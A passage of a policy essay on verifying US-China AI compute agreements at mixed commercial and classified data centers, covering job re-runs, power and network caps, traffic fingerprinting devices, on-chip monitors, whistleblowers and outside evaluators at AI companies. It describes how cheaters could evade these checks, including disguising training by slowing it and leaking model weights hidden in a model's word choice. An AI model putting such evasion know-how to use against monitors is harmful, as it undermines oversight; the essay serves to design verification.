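A register can contain false entries, so the inspector picks some jobs at random and has them run again in a data center that both sides trust. For a training job, the operator saves copies of the weights at intervals and records the data used between them. If the record is accurate, training from one saved copy on the same data should produce the next. The trusted data center reports only whether the results match.

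The inspector doesn't need to check many jobs. If an operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. The formula is 1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰.

In principle, the inspector learns nothing else, but the host would have to bring classified prompts, or weights trained on classified data, to a building that its rival had helped to secure. Scher and Thiergart think that AI code and weights could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons, and they call a mutually trusted data center "a tall order". *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, instead proposes checking inside the monitored site, so that confidential data never leaves it, even in encrypted form. This would remove the risk of taking secrets off site, but the inspecting side would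 still need to trust the computers that did the checking, and the host would have to let those computers process its secrets.

Ansari thinks the methods for proving how a model was trained still need research. The pilots are small. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system to re-run jobs on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes both the failures and the successes.

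For now, re-running jobs suits the commercial halls on a mixed campus much better than the classified ones. It would put the company's trade secrets at risk, which is a serious objection, but the government couldn't claim that the jobs were classified.

### Limits on power and network traffic

Inspectors can meter the power cable to a classified hall without entering the hall. If the cable can carry only 10 megawatts and there is no other supply, the hall can't run many more than 10,000 H100s. To avoid revealing surges in military activity, the meter could send an alarm only when the hall went over its power limit.

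Power readings are much worse at showing what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and other measurements, but in tests where nobody tried to deceive it. Scher and Thiergart point out that a cheater could make training look like ordinary use by running it, say, 20% slower. They suggest that an inspector could record an approved job's power pattern while reading its code, then later check that the pattern hadn't changed. In a classified hall, the host would probably refuse to show the code.

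Limits on network traffic rely on a difference between training and running a model. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data about how its weights should change, while a model answering questions in text needs only a modest connection for the questions and answers.

In the 10-megawatt hall, 10,000 chips might each produce 2,000 tokens a second. At four bytes a token, the hall would need an outgoing connection of about 640 megabits a second. If the chips were used in a training run elsewhere on the campus, sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights would take about seven hours over that connection. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates every few seconds. Limiting the cable to that speed could therefore keep the hall out of a normal training run, and the inspector would learn only that traffic stayed below the limit.

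To keep a hall used for secret work from training a model by itself, Scher and Thiergart propose dividing its chips into small groups, of 128 for example, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between them. One group would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors would have to see the cabling, but they wouldn't need to see any code. They could check the cabling before the secret work began, although somebody would still have to make sure that nobody changed it later.

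The slow links could burden the military. Its analysts use AI on drone footage and satellite pictures, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limits might allow text but not images or video.

Researchers also disagree about how long this method will work. Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the best options if governments need verification soon, because it requires only minor changes to existing equipment. Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative and external limits on cluster size as near-term. He notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds by exchanging updates much less often. Those models are small by frontier standards, so the limits probably still work against the largest runs, but an agreement meant to last ten years shouldn't depend on them alone.

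### Recording fingerprints of all traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for every data cable that connects a data center to the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet where a cheater could hide a message, and sends the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
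2. It computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and it doesn't reveal the data.
3. It sends only the hashes to the inspector. The host gets a copy of the same signal and can check that nothing else is leaving.
4. Later, the inspector chooses some of the hashes, and the host has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which compares it with the declared jobs.

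The host would have to keep the original data for as long as the agreement required. At a military site, this would mean storing every question analysts asked and every answer they received, perhaps for years. Security officers might worry more about a spy getting into that archive than about the inspector's hashes.

The device is also meant to stop a slightly different kind of cheating, in which someone trains a secret model in a data center and then moves the results out. It makes that hard, but a military that trained a model in its own closed hall could leave it there and use it over the classified network. The inspector could catch this only by asking the host to produce and re-run some of the model's answers, which might be classified.

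A cheater could still smuggle data out by hiding it in a model's choice of words, at about 0.1 bits per token by Cankaya and colleagues' estimate. At that rate, 200,000 chips answering questions at full speed could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. By the same calculation, a hall with 10,000 chips would take about six weeks.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not yet tested the full design. The design assumes that the data center has no hidden cable or radio. To guard against these, *A system overview* calls for continuous records of who enters the building and which devices they touch, and for sensors that the inspecting side installs to detect radio signals. A classified hall is probably the worst place to ask for either, because the records would identify cleared staff and the sensors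 would put a rival's electronics in a room designed to keep them out.

### Monitors inside the servers, and insiders

More intrusive designs put the monitor next to the chip. Scher and Thiergart describe a small secure processor that shares a tamper-proof box with an AI chip and can record what is in the chip's memory. They estimate that a simple version that reports the chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters that count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough of them were in use.

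A government would have good reason to keep such a processor away from classified work, since a flaw in it could expose everything on the chip. Some versions could also shut the chip down if an international authority withdrew the chip's license, which would give outsiders power over a military system.

Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Training a large model takes many engineers, and only one would have to report it. However, a cleared engineer could go to prison for revealing what happens in a classified hall. An agreement would need to protect a very narrow kind of report, such as "someone is training a large model here", and the host country's law would have to allow it.

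### Four ways to deal with a closed hall

None of these methods makes a 10,000-chip military hall as easy to check as a commercial one. Negotiators could exclude the hall from the agreement, cap its size, check it from outside or require the military to put it somewhere else.

| Option | What inspectors could establish | How a cheater would exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude the hall | Nothing about what is inside | Train there and keep adding chips |
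| Cap its chips or power | The most computing it could do in a given time | Train for longer, install more efficient chips or combine several capped halls |
| Check it from outside | Its maximum power use, and that it isn't part of an ordinary training run elsewhere | Train a model entirely inside the hall and use it there |
| Move it to another site | That the commercial campus has no closed areas | Send chips to the closed site and train there |

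Nobody appears to have compared these four options for a military hall, but researchers generally favor keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites. Harack and colleagues recommend this, as do Scher and Thiergart. Scher and Thiergart would exclude a data center only if its chips were too few or of the wrong kind to support a large training run, so they would not exclude a hall with 10,000 H100s.

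The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues is stricter. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, chips that inspectors can't verify must be switched off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This would work very well against a cheater, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to switch off Maven to satisfy a foreign inspector.

Moving the hall to another site makes the commercial campus much easier to inspect, because inspectors can then account for all the compute there. They still can't account for the compute at the other site. An agreement would still need to cap the military's computing across the whole country, since twenty halls of 2 megawatts each could hold 40,000 chips. Inspectors could enforce the cap by tracking new chips from the factory and recording how many went to closed sites. They wouldn't have to enter those sites, but the military would have to let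 them learn its chip total.

Combining separate sites with a national cap therefore looks like the best of these choices. A country could have some unverified computing, but less than a forbidden run would need. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, the military could have quite a lot, since 50,000 chips would take a year and seven months to reach the limit at the rates used above. If the limit were 10²⁵, 800 chips could reach it within a year, so the military would have to accept either a very small allowance or some checks inside its halls.

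Closed halls are only part of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They expect many of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is a hundred times the number in the example's closed hall, though the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners. Satellites can reliably find a stand-alone data center above 10 megawatts, mainly by spotting its cooling equipment, if nobody is hiding it. They would be little help with a hall of the same size inside a gigawatt campus, where cooling equipment is everywhere.

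### What the US and China might accept

The most recent joint work on this is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals into claims that another country can check, and how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust. They group the methods into three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They don't present any arrangement as already acceptable to both governments, and they call for more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

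Inspectors can check some claims about a closed hall without entering it. For example, they need only a meter to check that the hall never draws more than 2 megawatts, but they cannot check that it does only defensive work without going inside.

The two governments may prefer different methods, since China has more to fear from chip counts and the US from anything that brings foreigners close to its developers' weights. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on a Tsinghua University website, Dong favors tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. He argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. In theory, this would suit both governments, but research that Ansari cites finds the cryptography still far too slow for frontier-scale training. Chip counts are therefore the only method ready now, and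 they are also the method China has most reason to refuse.

Mistrust between the US and China is an obstacle to inspection. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China had stolen AI technology. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A shared test site with no secrets in it would be an easy place to begin, because engineers from both countries could try to break the equipment before either government had to rely on it.

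### Outside evaluators at American companies

Some outsiders already work inside American frontier developers. On October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

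In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Both companies gave outside evaluators some access despite their classified work for the Pentagon. That access presumably stops at the classified work, because a company can't decide for itself to show someone classified information. An inspector would need roughly the same arrangement at a mixed site, with a closed area, broad access elsewhere and a limited right to redact.

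These evaluations resemble treaty inspections only in part, because the companies volunteered and chose the evaluators, none of whom works for a rival government. Anthropic can tolerate an unfavorable report more easily than the US could tolerate a Chinese intelligence officer on an inspection team. A treaty would also need someone other than the host to decide whether a redaction was narrow enough, since a host with something to hide would want to make that decision itself.

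Even American competitors have found it difficult to give each other access. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's models. The plan covered only public models, which each company could already use as a customer.

The White House is now asking for outside checks as well. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that the companies signed with Trump in September.

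Four of the six (Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are also among the companies the Pentagon cleared for its classified networks in May. The administration evidently thinks a company can do classified work and still admit auditors, at least ones it hires itself. It's less clear what the auditors will be allowed to see. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
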